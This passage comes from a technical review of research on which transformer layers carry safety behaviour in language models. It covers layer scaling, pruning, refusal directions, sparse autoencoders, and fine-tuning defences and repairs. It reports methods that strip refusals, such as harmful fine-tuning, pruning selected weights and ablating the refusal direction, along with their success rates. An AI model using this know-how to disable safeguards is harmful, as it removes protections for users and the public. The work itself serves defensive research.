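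LARF strengthens and weakens one layer at a time, by 10% and by 20%, and counts refusals on 110 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding verbs. If c⁺ is the number of refusals with the layer strengthened by a fraction α, and c⁻ the number with it weakened by the same fraction, then the layer's score is

k = (c⁺ − c⁻)/α

The method keeps the larger of the two values for α = 0.1 and α = 0.2. Layer 13 had the highest score in Llama-3, with k = 370, which means a difference of 37 refusals at α = 0.1 or 74 at α = 0.2.

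The LARF team scaled all seven weight matrices in a layer. Because the layer's output depends on products of these matrices, it changes by a larger percentage than the weights do. In the feed-forward network, three of the matrices combine, so scaling each by 1.1 makes the network's addition to the residual stream roughly a third larger (1.1³ ≈ 1.33).

LARF tests the last layers but not the first eleven. It starts at layer 11 because it assumes, following *Safety Layers*, that earlier layers have no safety awareness. But *Safety Layers* places the important layers of Llama-3 at 6–12, so LARF skips five of those seven. Its choice of layer 13 shows only that this layer was the most sensitive of those tested.

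Phi-3-mini is a better test of whether the two methods agree, because LARF's search included all of layers 11–15. It selected layer 21 instead. In Qwen2 it selected layer 25, the third from last of 28. Strengthening or weakening one of the last layers can therefore change refusals more than doing the same to any middle layer, at least in one model and for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

After choosing the layer, LARF averages the hidden embeddings of 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and separately averages those of the same requests paired with compliant answers. It then gives each training example a high score if its embedding is closer to the compliant average than to the refusal average. To test the ranking, the LARF team fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and measured how many harmful requests from the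 HarmBench benchmark succeeded. The success rate was 3.5% before fine-tuning, 18.5% after training on random examples, 39.0% after training on the highest-ranked examples and 0% after training on the lowest-ranked.

Removing the highest-scoring examples from a customer's data had a smaller effect. The team took 10,000 examples from each of three specialist datasets and compared removing the 2,000 with the highest scores to removing 2,000 at random. The table gives success rates on DirectHarm4, another benchmark of harmful requests.

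| Training data | Llama-3, random → LARF | Llama-3.1, random → LARF | Qwen2.5, random → LARF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 28.00 → 22.00 | 14.50 → 10.25 | 37.50 → 31.50 |
| Medical questions | 29.25 → 28.75 | 11.00 → 10.25 | 25.75 → 20.50 |
| Maths | 18.75 → 18.00 | 14.50 → 14.50 | 26.25 → 25.50 |

LARF never did worse than random removal, but it improved the rate by more than one point in only four of nine cases. Its main advantage is speed. Ranking the Alpaca data took half an hour on one graphics card, while a gradient-based method took three hours on four cards.

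The ranking does seem to depend on the choice of layer. When the team repeated the ranking in Llama-3 with hidden embeddings from each of layers 11 to 31, layer 13's embeddings picked out the most damaging examples. This is evidence about what can be read from the embeddings at layer 13, not about that layer's weights. The ranking may also depend partly on the form of the answers. In Llama-3.1, the highest-ranked Alpaca answers averaged 349 tokens, compared with 48 for the lowest-ranked and 138 for the whole dataset. Refusals are usually short, so an embedding that reflects only length would produce some of the same ranking.

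### Earlier results from pruning

Two studies from 2024 removed parts of the model instead of scaling them. In the first, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues deleted runs of consecutive layers, up to half the model at a time, and looked at the answers to harmful prompts. When a deletion produced a harmful answer, they recorded the deleted layers as candidates. They labeled the layers that came up most often across the prompts as safety layers.

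In the four models they tested, these were mostly early layers. For their defence, they selected layers 4–6 of Llama-2-7B and 2–6 of Mistral-7B. They conclude that almost none of the later layers contribute to the defence against harmful requests.

The design allows for deleting late layers, so this conclusion doesn't rest only on leaving them out. If a model still refuses without some of its late layers, it doesn't need those layers to refuse. However, the search for a given prompt stops at the first harmful answer. If it works upwards from layer 1, early layers have more chances to become candidates, because the search never reaches the later ones for many prompts. It also stops when the answer turns into nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, so it can't identify a layer that the model needs for both refusal and fluent text.

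Zhao and colleagues then edited the selected layers to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusal. They also edited layers 13–15, which their test had not picked out, to involve more of the model in the defence. The edits aimed to make layers 29–31 favour safe answers, because those layers often favoured the harmful answer when a jailbreak succeeded. The average jailbreak success rate fell to 11.3% on Mistral and almost to zero on Llama-2. Since the edits covered early and middle layers together, the result doesn't show that editing the early ones alone would have been enough.

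In the second study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed individual weights from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. They gave each weight a SNIP score (weight times gradient) on refusals and another on ordinary instructions, then removed the weights that scored high only on refusals. Removing 2.41% of the 7B model's weights raised the share of harmful prompts it answered from 0 to 92% and lowered its average accuracy on six ordinary tests from 0.58 to 0.51.

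The team had to exclude the weights needed for ordinary tasks from the removal. When it removed the weights with the highest refusal scores without this step, the model also stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35. Deleting weights can't separate safety from general ability if it damages the whole model, and deleting whole layers has the same problem.

The study by Wei and colleagues wasn't designed to measure the role of depth, though it is often relevant to arguments about it. The method ranks each weight only against the others in the same row of the same matrix, so every row in every layer contributes the same share of high-scoring weights before the subtraction, however important the layer is. This design spreads the selected weights through the model, including the last layers, and the overall figure of 3% doesn't show which layers contribute most.

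### Early, middle or spread out

The next table shows the layers each method selected. A dash means the study gives no selection for that model. The table leaves out Wei and colleagues because they didn't select layers.

| Model (number of layers) | Zhao and colleagues | Safety Layers | LARF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B (32) | 4–6 | 6–14 | – |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 2–6 | – | 16 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | – | 6–12 | 13 |
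| Phi-3-mini (32) | – | 11–15 | 21 |
| Gemma-2B (18) | – | 6–11 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | – | – | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | – | – | 18 |
| Qwen2 (28) | – | – | 25 |

Whenever two of the methods were applied to the same model, they disagreed about which layers matter for safety. *Safety Layers* describes its ranges as entirely different from those of Zhao and colleagues, although both include layer 6 of Llama-2. A later attempt to reproduce the *Safety Layers* result failed, as the section on the choice of harmful data explains.

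The methods disagree partly because they test different things. Deleting a layer shows whether the model still refuses without it, and an early layer is likely to matter because every later layer depends on its output. Strengthening a layer shows whether more of its usual output produces more refusals. A layer can matter in one test but not the other. In the earlier toy model, deleting the layer that detects harm ends all refusals, but strengthening it doesn't increase refusals of harmless requests, because the flag stays at zero for those.

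The search ranges explain more of the disagreement. LARF couldn't have chosen layers 2–6 of Mistral, and *Safety Layers* couldn't have chosen layer 21 of Phi-3-mini by scaling, because their scaling tests didn't cover those layers. Only LARF and Zhao and colleagues altered the last layers directly and looked for an effect on refusal. LARF found its most sensitive layer close to the output in one of six models, and Zhao and colleagues found almost no role for late layers in four models.

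### Why freezing helped in one study and failed in another

Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a few harmless Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest refusal scores. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that the model answered afterwards.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 53 | 91 | 94 |
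| 9.61% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 28.83% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.05% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.27% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two thirds of the model barely helped once the attack used 50 examples. Safety Layers reports much better protection from freezing 9 of the same model's 32 layers, or about 28% of its layer weights. Since the smaller frozen set worked better, its size can't explain the difference.

Training settings can't fully explain why freezing whole layers worked better than freezing scattered weights. Safety Layers repeated the experiment of Wei and colleagues with its own data and learning rates, freezing the same proportion of the model as in the Safety Layers method. With the "Sure" data, freezing scattered weights left harm rates of 41.92% in Llama-3, 58.07% in Llama-2, 54.81% in Gemma-2B and 81.35% in Phi-3-mini. Compared with freezing nothing, this lowered the rate by six points in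 Phi-3-mini and made a difference of less than one point in the other three models. Freezing whole layers kept all four rates below 7%.

A likely reason is that scattered freezing still lets every layer change what it does. Each number in a layer's output comes from multiplying a row of weights by an input. For an input of (1, 2, 1, 3) and weights (1, 0, 2, 1), the output is 6. If the first three weights are frozen, changing the last one from 1 to −1 moves the output to 0. In Llama-2, a row typically has 4,096 weights, and well over a thousand of them remain free even when two thirds of the model is frozen. A completely frozen layer, by contrast, always gives the same output for the same input, though its input can still change because the layers before it are free to train.

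The attacks also differed in strength. Wei and colleagues brought Llama-2-7B-chat to 94% with 100 harmless examples, while Safety Layers reports only 10.58% for the same model with 1,000 ordinary examples and nothing frozen. The figures aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that Safety Layers tested frozen layers against a much milder attack, at least with the ordinary data. Neither study tested whole-layer freezing under the harsher conditions.

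Learning rate may matter most for the harmful mixtures. Safety Layers used a rate of 0.00001 for these, 30 times lower than its rate for harmless data in Llama-2 and 60 times lower in Phi-3-mini. A low rate keeps the weights closer to their starting point and gives the unfrozen layers less opportunity to learn to bypass the frozen ones. A fine-tuning provider can enforce a low rate, but someone who downloads an open model can choose any rate and unfreeze the layers.

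In both studies, other layers can compensate. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes through the model that bypass the original safety mechanism, much as layer 25 in the toy model learned to cancel the refusal score. The results with harmful mixtures fit this explanation. As the number of harmful examples rose from 50 to 200, the harm rate of Phi-3-mini with its chosen layers frozen rose from 8.1% to 78.8%, and that rise must have come from changes in layers outside the frozen range.

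## What the activations of each layer show

Researchers can also examine the hidden embeddings a model produces when it processes harmful and harmless text, without changing its weights. This takes only ordinary runs of the model, so it is easy to cover every layer, including those that some of the scaling tests skipped. But a safety signal can be readable at a layer that did nothing to produce it, as in the earlier toy model. Four such studies found their signals anywhere from a quarter of the way through the model to the last layer.

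### The refusal direction

The simplest method is to average the hidden embeddings of harmful requests, average those of harmless requests, and subtract the second average from the first. If the two averages are (5, 1) and (2, 1), the difference is (3, 0), which points in the direction (1, 0). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 requests of each kind.

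They calculated a difference vector at every layer, for each of the template tokens that follow the request, and then looked for the one whose removal best suppressed refusal. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from a hidden embedding h gives

h′ = h − (r·h)r

Removing the direction r = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). When the team removed the direction at every layer and every token, the models stopped refusing many harmful requests. An equivalent edit to the weights of Llama-2-7B made it comply with 79.9% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, or 22.6% when its default safety instructions preceded the request. Adding the vector at the single layer it came from had the opposite effect, and one model refused to list the benefits of yoga.

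Arditi and colleagues left the last fifth of each model (layers 26–31 in a 32-layer model) out of their search for a refusal direction. Near the output, a hidden embedding largely determines the next word, so removing a direction there might only stop the model from writing the "I" of "I cannot". They excluded these layers because they wanted a more general feature, so the exclusion is not evidence that the layers are irrelevant.

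The selected vector came from layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. Across all 13 models, it came from between 26% and 78% of the way through the layers. The highest figure is for Qwen-72B, where the vector came from layer 62 and the search only covered layers up to 63, so the limit may have affected the result. In Llama-2-7B, the search included layers 22–25, the first four of the ten that Liu and colleagues called safety-irrelevant, but layer 14 still gave the most effective vector. This doesn't establish that the later layers are irrelevant to safety, because the weight edit changes every matrix that adds to the residual stream, including those in the last layers, and so can't show which layers matter.

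A single direction probably doesn't fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals for safety reasons and refusals of unclear requests, and finds a different direction for each. But steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

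A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work that found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and another for refusal in the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar split after fine-tuning. They trained the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 harmless worked solutions to maths, coding and other reasoning problems. Afterwards, the 3B model complied with 20.33% of 300 harmful requests, up from 10.00%, and the 7B model complied with 25.33%, up from 13.33%. Compliance didn't rise in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B after training on the same kind of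 data, so the increase isn't a general effect of learning to reason.

Zhu and colleagues trained two probes at each layer, both before and after fine-tuning. One classified requests as harmful or harmless, and the other predicted whether the model would refuse a harmful request. The first was about 98% accurate before fine-tuning and at least as accurate afterwards. The second predicted refusal better than chance at some layers before fine-tuning, but afterwards it did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. The team concludes that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it. Tian and colleagues' probes also separated harmful from harmless requests after harmful fine-tuning, which is consistent with the models still recognising harm.

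The evidence about the decision is weaker than the evidence about recognition. The probe's accuracy fell to chance, but the refusal rate did not, although the paper's introduction says it did. The fine-tuned 7B model still refused about three quarters of the harmful requests. The probe also had few examples of compliance to learn from, since the original 3B model complied with only about 26 of the 300 requests. Always guessing "refuse" would be right more than 91% of the time. The probe first beat that baseline at layer 18, by about two requests.

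After fine-tuning, the choice between refusing and complying may also happen later, while the model writes out its reasoning. Written reasoning appeared in 46% of the 3B model's answers and 60% of the 7B model's. About 40% of those answers were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of answers without reasoning. If the choice happens during the reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt can't detect it, even if the refusal mechanism is intact. Two thirds of the harmful answers with reasoning mentioned safety or ethical concerns, which is further evidence that the models could still recognize harmful requests.

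The harmful and harmless requests used for the recognition probe came from different datasets, so the probe could have separated them partly by topic or style.

### Where fine-tuning changes the embeddings

To find the layers where fine-tuning had affected safety most, Zhu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of hidden embeddings for the same prompts. Let each row of X be one prompt's embedding before fine-tuning and each row of Y its embedding afterwards, with the average subtracted from each set. Then

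CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 if two sets of activations differ only by a rotation or a uniform change of scale, and lower if the activations for different prompts have moved relative to one another. Zhu and colleagues measured change as 1 − CKA and divided the change on harmful requests by the change on harmless ones. Dividing harmful gradient norms by harmless ones in the same way would remove much of the effect of depth.

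Two layers of the 7B model show why the correction matters. At layer 17, the change was 0.220 on harmful requests and 0.147 on harmless ones, a ratio of 1.50. At layer 27, the last, the changes were larger, 0.326 on harmful requests and 0.424 on harmless ones, but the ratio was only 0.77. The last layer had changed a great deal, mostly in ways that weren't specific to safety.

The ratio was highest at layers 15–19 of the 7B model and layers 20–26 of the 3B model. These boundaries are a little arbitrary, because layers 5, 6, 9 and 10 of the 7B model have ratios of 1.31 to 1.33, about the same as layers 15 and 16. Zhu and colleagues excluded the early layers because those layers had changed very little overall.

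They then tried to prevent the damage. For each layer, they found a safety direction by subtracting the average embedding of compliant answers from that of refusals. During fine-tuning, they penalised any shift along this direction at the chosen layers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models complied with afterwards.

| Model | Layers with the penalty | Harmful answers |
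| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers) | None | 20.33 |
| | 20–26 | 18.67 |
| | 19–32 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | None | 25.33 |
| | 15–19 | 11.33 |
| | 15–23 | 19.33 |

Extending the penalty to layers nearer the output helped the 3B model and harmed the 7B model. Both differences are about three standard errors with 300 requests, but each figure comes from a single training run. The 7B result resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that perturbing the last layers weakens Vaccine. In the 3B model, penalising only layers 20–26 did not reduce the shift in later layers, and safety recovered only when the penalty extended into the last quarter of the layers.

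Zhu and colleagues trained adapters throughout the model, so a penalty on the embedding at layer 32 limits the combined effect of every layer up to that point. The penalty therefore doesn't isolate the weights of the layers it covers.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single coordinate of a hidden embedding usually responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the embedding as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Every feature has its own direction. If one feature has the value 3 and direction (1, 0), another has the value 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and the rest are zero, the embedding is approximately

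3·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6)

Setting the second feature to zero leaves (3, 0), so researchers can also use the features to alter the model.

In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the features of safe and unsafe examples in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The two groups overlapped heavily in layers 0–6, began to separate in layers 7–14 and were almost completely separate in layers 15–23. They overlapped more again in layers 24 and 25.

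This drop in the last two layers only weakly supports the claim that late layers matter little. It comes from two-dimensional plots, and groups that overlap in two dimensions may still be easy to separate in the full space. The examples also included the answers, so the plots may partly reflect differences in wording between refusals and compliant answers. And the model apparently hadn't had safety training yet, so the separation can't have come from it.

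Wang and colleagues used the safety features to choose the starting point for LoRA adapters, then trained the adapters to refuse. They varied which layers had adapters and measured the percentage of safe answers.

| Layers with adapters | Safe answers |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 95.4 |
| 15 | 95.4 |
| 20 | 96.2 |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8 |
| All 26 | 92.4 |

They attribute the lower score for all 26 layers to noise from layers that hold no safety information. But layer 5, where safe and unsafe examples barely separated, did as well as layer 15. The experiment also changes the number of layers and their position together, the same flaw as in Liu and colleagues' comparison of 20 and 32 perturbed layers. Nobody trained the last layers alone, or every layer except the last two. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team's chosen set included layers 25 and 30 of 32, and 99.2% of the model's answers were safe.

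In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) make the strongest case for late layers. They applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using questions in eight languages about harmful uses of technology. For each layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one, then recorded the layer where each group was most informative.

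Three models, eight languages and two groups of features give 48 peaks, and 45 of them lie in the last third of the model. The three exceptions are all in Llama, at layers 14, 18 and 19. Llama's last third is layers 22–31, the same positions as the ten layers that Liu and colleagues called safety-irrelevant in Llama-2-7B.

Changing the features at late layers also changed the answers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar set the five harm features to zero at one peak layer per model while the model answered questions in Hindi.

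| Model | Layer | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Fluent answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 of 32 | 27.16% | 8.21% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 of 28 | 50.93% | 19.64% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39 of 42 | 10.86% | 7.54% | 95.4% |

Some of the improvement may come from incoherent text, because the judge models had instructions to count incoherent answers as safe. The two largest drops in harmful answers occurred in the two models that lost the most fluency. But incoherence can't explain why amplifying harm features at layer 34 of Gemma raised harmful answers to Arabic questions from 4.71% to 8.79%. So the hidden embeddings in late layers still influence whether an answer is harmful. It is unclear whether the late layers produced these features or received them from earlier layers.

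### Why the studies disagree

The models have 18 to 80 layers, so the next table also gives each position as a percentage of depth (the layer number, counted from 0, divided by the number of layers). On this scale, Liu and colleagues' last ten layers of Llama-2-7B start at 69%.

| Study | Model | What the layers have in common | Layers | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Most effective refusal direction | 14 | 44% |
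| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Clearest separation of safe and unsafe examples | 15–23 | 58–88% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Most safety-specific change | 20–26 | 56–72% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Most safety-specific change | 15–19 | 54–68% |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Llama-3.1-8B | Most informative features | 14–31 | 44–97% |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Qwen2.5-7B | Most informative features | 21–27 | 75–96% |
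| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Gemma-2-9B | Most informative features | 28–40 | 67–95% |

Part of the disagreement is over which layers count as late. Upadhyaya and Sikdar call the last third of a model late. Wang and colleagues describe layers 15–23 of Gemma-2-2B as middle to deep, but about two thirds of those layers would be late by Upadhyaya and Sikdar's definition. Arditi and colleagues excluded only the last fifth of layers.

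Two teams studied Qwen2.5-7B and got ranges of layers that don't overlap. Different definitions can't explain this, but the teams measured different things. Zhu and colleagues looked for the layers that fine-tuning had changed most on harmful requests, relative to harmless ones. Upadhyaya and Sikdar looked for the layers where the unmodified model's answer was easiest to predict before it answered. These should be near the output, where the model is about to choose the first word. LARF's scaling test identified layer 18 of this model, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' result.

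The activations of late layers also include what earlier layers computed. Layer 20 computes its hidden embeddings entirely from those after layer 19, so across all tokens they can't contain any information about the prompt that was missing after layer 19. A later layer can only move information between tokens or make it easier to read. Suppose layers 11 to 15 each add 1 to the refusal score of a harmful request and nothing to that of a harmless one, and later layers add nothing to either. The gap between the two scores is then 1 after layer 11 and 5 after layer 15. A measure of separation would reach its maximum at layer 15 even though all five layers contributed equally, and it would be just as high at layer 30, which contributed nothing.

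One way to separate the two is to take only what a layer adds to the residual stream, uₗ, and calculate its component along the refusal direction, uₗ·r. In this example, the result is 1 for each of layers 11 to 15 and 0 for layer 30. The calculation misses indirect contributions. In the toy model, the layer that detects harm would score 0, even though the model never refuses without it.

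## Which layers attacks change and defences need

Even if a layer's hidden embeddings contain a readable signal, researchers need a separate test to learn how much a defence would weaken if it left that layer unchanged. They can train the same defence several times, freeze a different group of layers each time, and attack the resulting models. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B-chat in *Representation Noising* and found that their defence barely needed the late layers. Yet harmful fine-tuning strongly affects layers near the output, and methods that repair a damaged model select layers at very different depths.

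### A defence with the last layers frozen

Rosati and colleagues consider a developer who publishes a model's weights and can't control what anyone does with them. Their defence, RepNoise, tries to remove the information the model needs to produce harmful text, so that an attacker can't recover it quickly. It minimises

L = L_harmless + α·L_noise − β·L_harmful

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. The second measures, at each layer, how far the hidden embeddings of harmful text are from random noise. The third raises the loss on harmful answers. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms.

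The team then attacked the defended models by training them on harmful examples from BeaverTails. The table gives average scores from a harmfulness classifier. These scores run from about 0 to 1 and aren't comparable with the percentages in other studies. The layers stay frozen only while the defender trains the model, and the attacker can change all of them.

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, doubled learning rate |
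| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Only the last | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Freezing layers 20–31 raised the score by at most 0.02. This group includes all ten layers that Liu and colleagues called safety-irrelevant in Llama-2-7B. It is also slightly larger than the other two groups, so its small effect can't be due to freezing fewer layers. Freezing layers 0–10 removed the protection completely, and against the weakest attack, the model with these layers frozen did worse than the undefended one.

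Freezing only the last layer (layer 31) gave a score of 0.67 after 10,000 examples, but freezing layers 20–31 gave 0.13. These results conflict, because the defence can't depend on changing layer 31 if it works with layers 20–31 frozen. The most likely explanation is a poor training run, since Rosati and colleagues describe RepNoise as sensitive to its settings. If so, the other rows may also be less reliable than they look.

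The early layers probably matter so much because RepNoise is meant to destroy the information in harmful text, and if the early layers turn that text into noise, every later layer receives noise. If only the late layers do this, the information survives in the earlier embeddings, and an attacker can retrain the late layers to use it. Vaccine and Targeted Vaccine aren't meant to destroy information, so they may need different layers.

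Even with the late weights frozen, RepNoise can push the embeddings at layer 30 towards noise by changing earlier layers. The experiment therefore shows that this defence didn't need to train the late layers, but not that it would work without changing their embeddings.

A simpler version of the defence, without the noise term, supports the same conclusion. It scored 0.70 after an attack with 10,000 examples, almost as high as the undefended model. Rosati and colleagues compared each defended model's weights with those of a model after harmful fine-tuning. The largest differences were in the last layers for the simpler defence, while the differences for RepNoise were spread more evenly. Raising the loss on harmful answers apparently changes the last layers most. This is compatible with the small harmful gradients that Liu and colleagues found in those layers, because they measured gradient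 norms on hidden embeddings rather than weights.

RepNoise held up against categories of harm left out of its training, but only when the examples came from BeaverTails. It failed against a different set of harmful questions, and stronger attacks with more carefully chosen settings can also defeat it. The freezing experiment used BeaverTails for both defence and attack, so it doesn't show whether the late layers would matter more against unfamiliar data.

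### Where fine-tuning attacks act

An attack can mainly affect layers that a defence doesn't need to train. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of removing refusal from Llama-2-7B-chat. One dataset paired harmful requests with compliant answers. The other contained no explicit harm and taught the model to take on an obedient persona. Both made the model comply with most harmful requests.

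The two datasets changed the model differently. In the original model, a probe could distinguish harmful and harmless requests at about layer 14 and beyond. After training on explicit harm, the same probe was much less accurate beyond layer 19. After the persona training, it worked almost as well as before, although the model complied with harmful requests just as readily as the one trained on explicit harm.

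Tian and colleagues found that late-layer probes stayed accurate after harmful fine-tuning, but they trained new probes on the damaged models, while Leong and colleagues reused probes from the original model. Both results make sense if explicit harmful data leaves the information the probes detect in the late layers but changes the direction that encodes it. Any later layer that still uses the old direction would then miss that information.

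Leong and colleagues also converted what each layer adds to the residual stream into scores for the first word of the answer. With both datasets, the feed-forward network in the last layer contributed most to the shift from refusal to compliance in the answer's opening. Attention in the upper layers also contributed to this shift. The explicitly harmful data also weakened refusal through feed-forward networks in the upper middle of the model, where the persona data had little effect.

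These results show that the last layers help turn a refusal into a compliant answer after an attack, so "safety-irrelevant" describes them poorly. But the results don't show that the attack changed the last layer's weights most. That layer's output also changes when its input from earlier layers changes, and any layer close to the output has a large direct effect on the next word, whatever the topic.

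The findings are compatible with RepNoise's. Attackers may be able to override refusal easily by changing late layers, and for the same reason a defence built there may not last. In that case, training late layers before release would achieve little, but restricting or repairing them after a customer's fine-tuning could still help.

### How repair methods choose layers

A provider that repairs a model after fine-tuning can compare the weights before and after, so it doesn't have to predict which layers fine-tuning will damage. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) scores each adapter as SafeMERGE does, by the cosine similarity between the customer's update ΔW and its projection CΔW. If the score falls below a threshold, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW.

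The Safe LoRA experiments used adapters only on the query and value matrices of the attention blocks, which makes 64 adapters in Llama-2-7B-chat. The paper calls each adapter a layer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA projected seven of the 64, or 11%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it projected about 35%. These figures cover only attention adapters, so they can't show how much the feed-forward networks matter.

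An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded after fine-tuning on the mixed data.

| Model | No repair | Safe LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 45.45 | 8.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.61 | 10.30 |
| Gemma | 93.33 | 32.42 |

The repair cost less than one point of summary quality in the two Llama models and about 3.5 points in Gemma.

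The number of adapters to repair depends on how much of the data is harmful. Hsu and colleagues projected 7, 18 and 34 adapters in Llama-2-7B-chat when 10%, 30% and 50% of the examples were harmful, and all of them when every example was. Each layer has only two adapters, so 34 adapters span at least 17 of the 32 layers. A fixed list of a few important layers would have missed many of the adapters their rule marked as damaged.

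The projection can also shrink an update as well as change its direction. Suppose V, the difference between the chat and base weights, is a 2 × 2 matrix with 0.2 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C, which is VVᵀ/‖V‖, has about 0.18 and 0.04 on its diagonal, and an update of (1, 1) becomes (0.18, 0.04). The original and projected updates have a high cosine similarity of 0.86, but the projected update has only 13% of the original length. When V is small, projecting an adapter therefore removes most of what it learned. This may explain why projecting every adapter after purely harmful training cut the success rate in Llama-2-7B-chat from 95.76% to 3.03%, the same rate as before fine-tuning.

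If projection mostly deletes updates, projecting any seven adapters might help. Hsu and colleagues found that projecting more adapters tended to reduce summary quality. They didn't compare the seven lowest-scoring adapters with seven random ones, so it is unknown whether choosing adapters by score helps.

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) removes the adapters it identifies as unsafe using a distance measure called E-DIEM. One experiment varies the number of adapters removed from Llama-2-7B-chat, and another projects the selected adapters, as Safe LoRA does, instead of removing them. Both experiments select adapters with E-DIEM, so neither tests whether choosing them at random would work as well.

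*Panacea* (2025) adds a perturbation to the model after fine-tuning to counteract what it learned from harmful examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered the harmful score by 25.7%, 27.1% and 7.3% in three models. These reductions are for the complete method, so they don't measure how much any group of layers contributed. The paper also reports that the effect of individual layers on safety differs between models. If so, a list of layers from Llama-2-7B may be a poor guide to another model.

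### Repairing neurons within layers

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, repair individual neurons instead of whole adapters. Their method has three steps:

1. Make an extra-safe reference model by exaggerating the effect of safety training. If a weight is 1.0 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2 after further training on human preferences, the reference uses 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.38.
2. Find the neurons in the reference that contribute most to safe answers. By default, these are the top 20%.
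3. Compare those neurons with the same ones in the customer's model, and copy them from the reference where the two differ most.

The last step uses cosine similarity to make the comparison separately for each adapter. Like Targeted Vaccine, NLSR selects at random with unequal probabilities, so an adapter with low similarity is more likely, but not certain, to be repaired.

Yi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning the model on 1,000 examples from the film-review task, 5% of them harmful. The method reduced the harmful score from 56.6% to 20.4% without lowering accuracy on the reviews. The next table compares ways of choosing the neurons to copy.

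| Neurons copied from the reference | Harmful score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.6 |
| Random | 46.1 |
| Largest weight times input size (Wanda) | 31.4 |
| Largest weight times gradient (SNIP) | 30.1 |
| NLSR's own choice | 20.4 |

Copying random neurons lowered the score by about ten points, so part of the benefit comes from making the model more like a safer one. Informed choices of neurons lowered it much more. But the study has no equivalent test with randomly chosen layers.

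The results suggest that the choice of layers matters less than the choice of neurons. Yi and colleagues used Wanda, SNIP and their own method to find the most damaged layers, and the three selections often scored above 0.9 on their similarity measure. But the harmful scores in the table range from 20.4% to 31.4%. If the layers were nearly the same in these tests too, most of that gap must come from which neurons the methods picked within them.

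Yi and colleagues also repaired groups of layers separately, and repairing layers 8–11 reduced the harmful score most. Zong and colleagues' searches chose the same four layers first when copying feed-forward weights between models, and these layers fall within the range that *Safety Layers* found for Llama-3-8B. The agreement between three different methods is better evidence that these layers matter for safety than any one of the studies alone. Repairing them also greatly reduced accuracy on a news classification task, so they aren't used only for safety.

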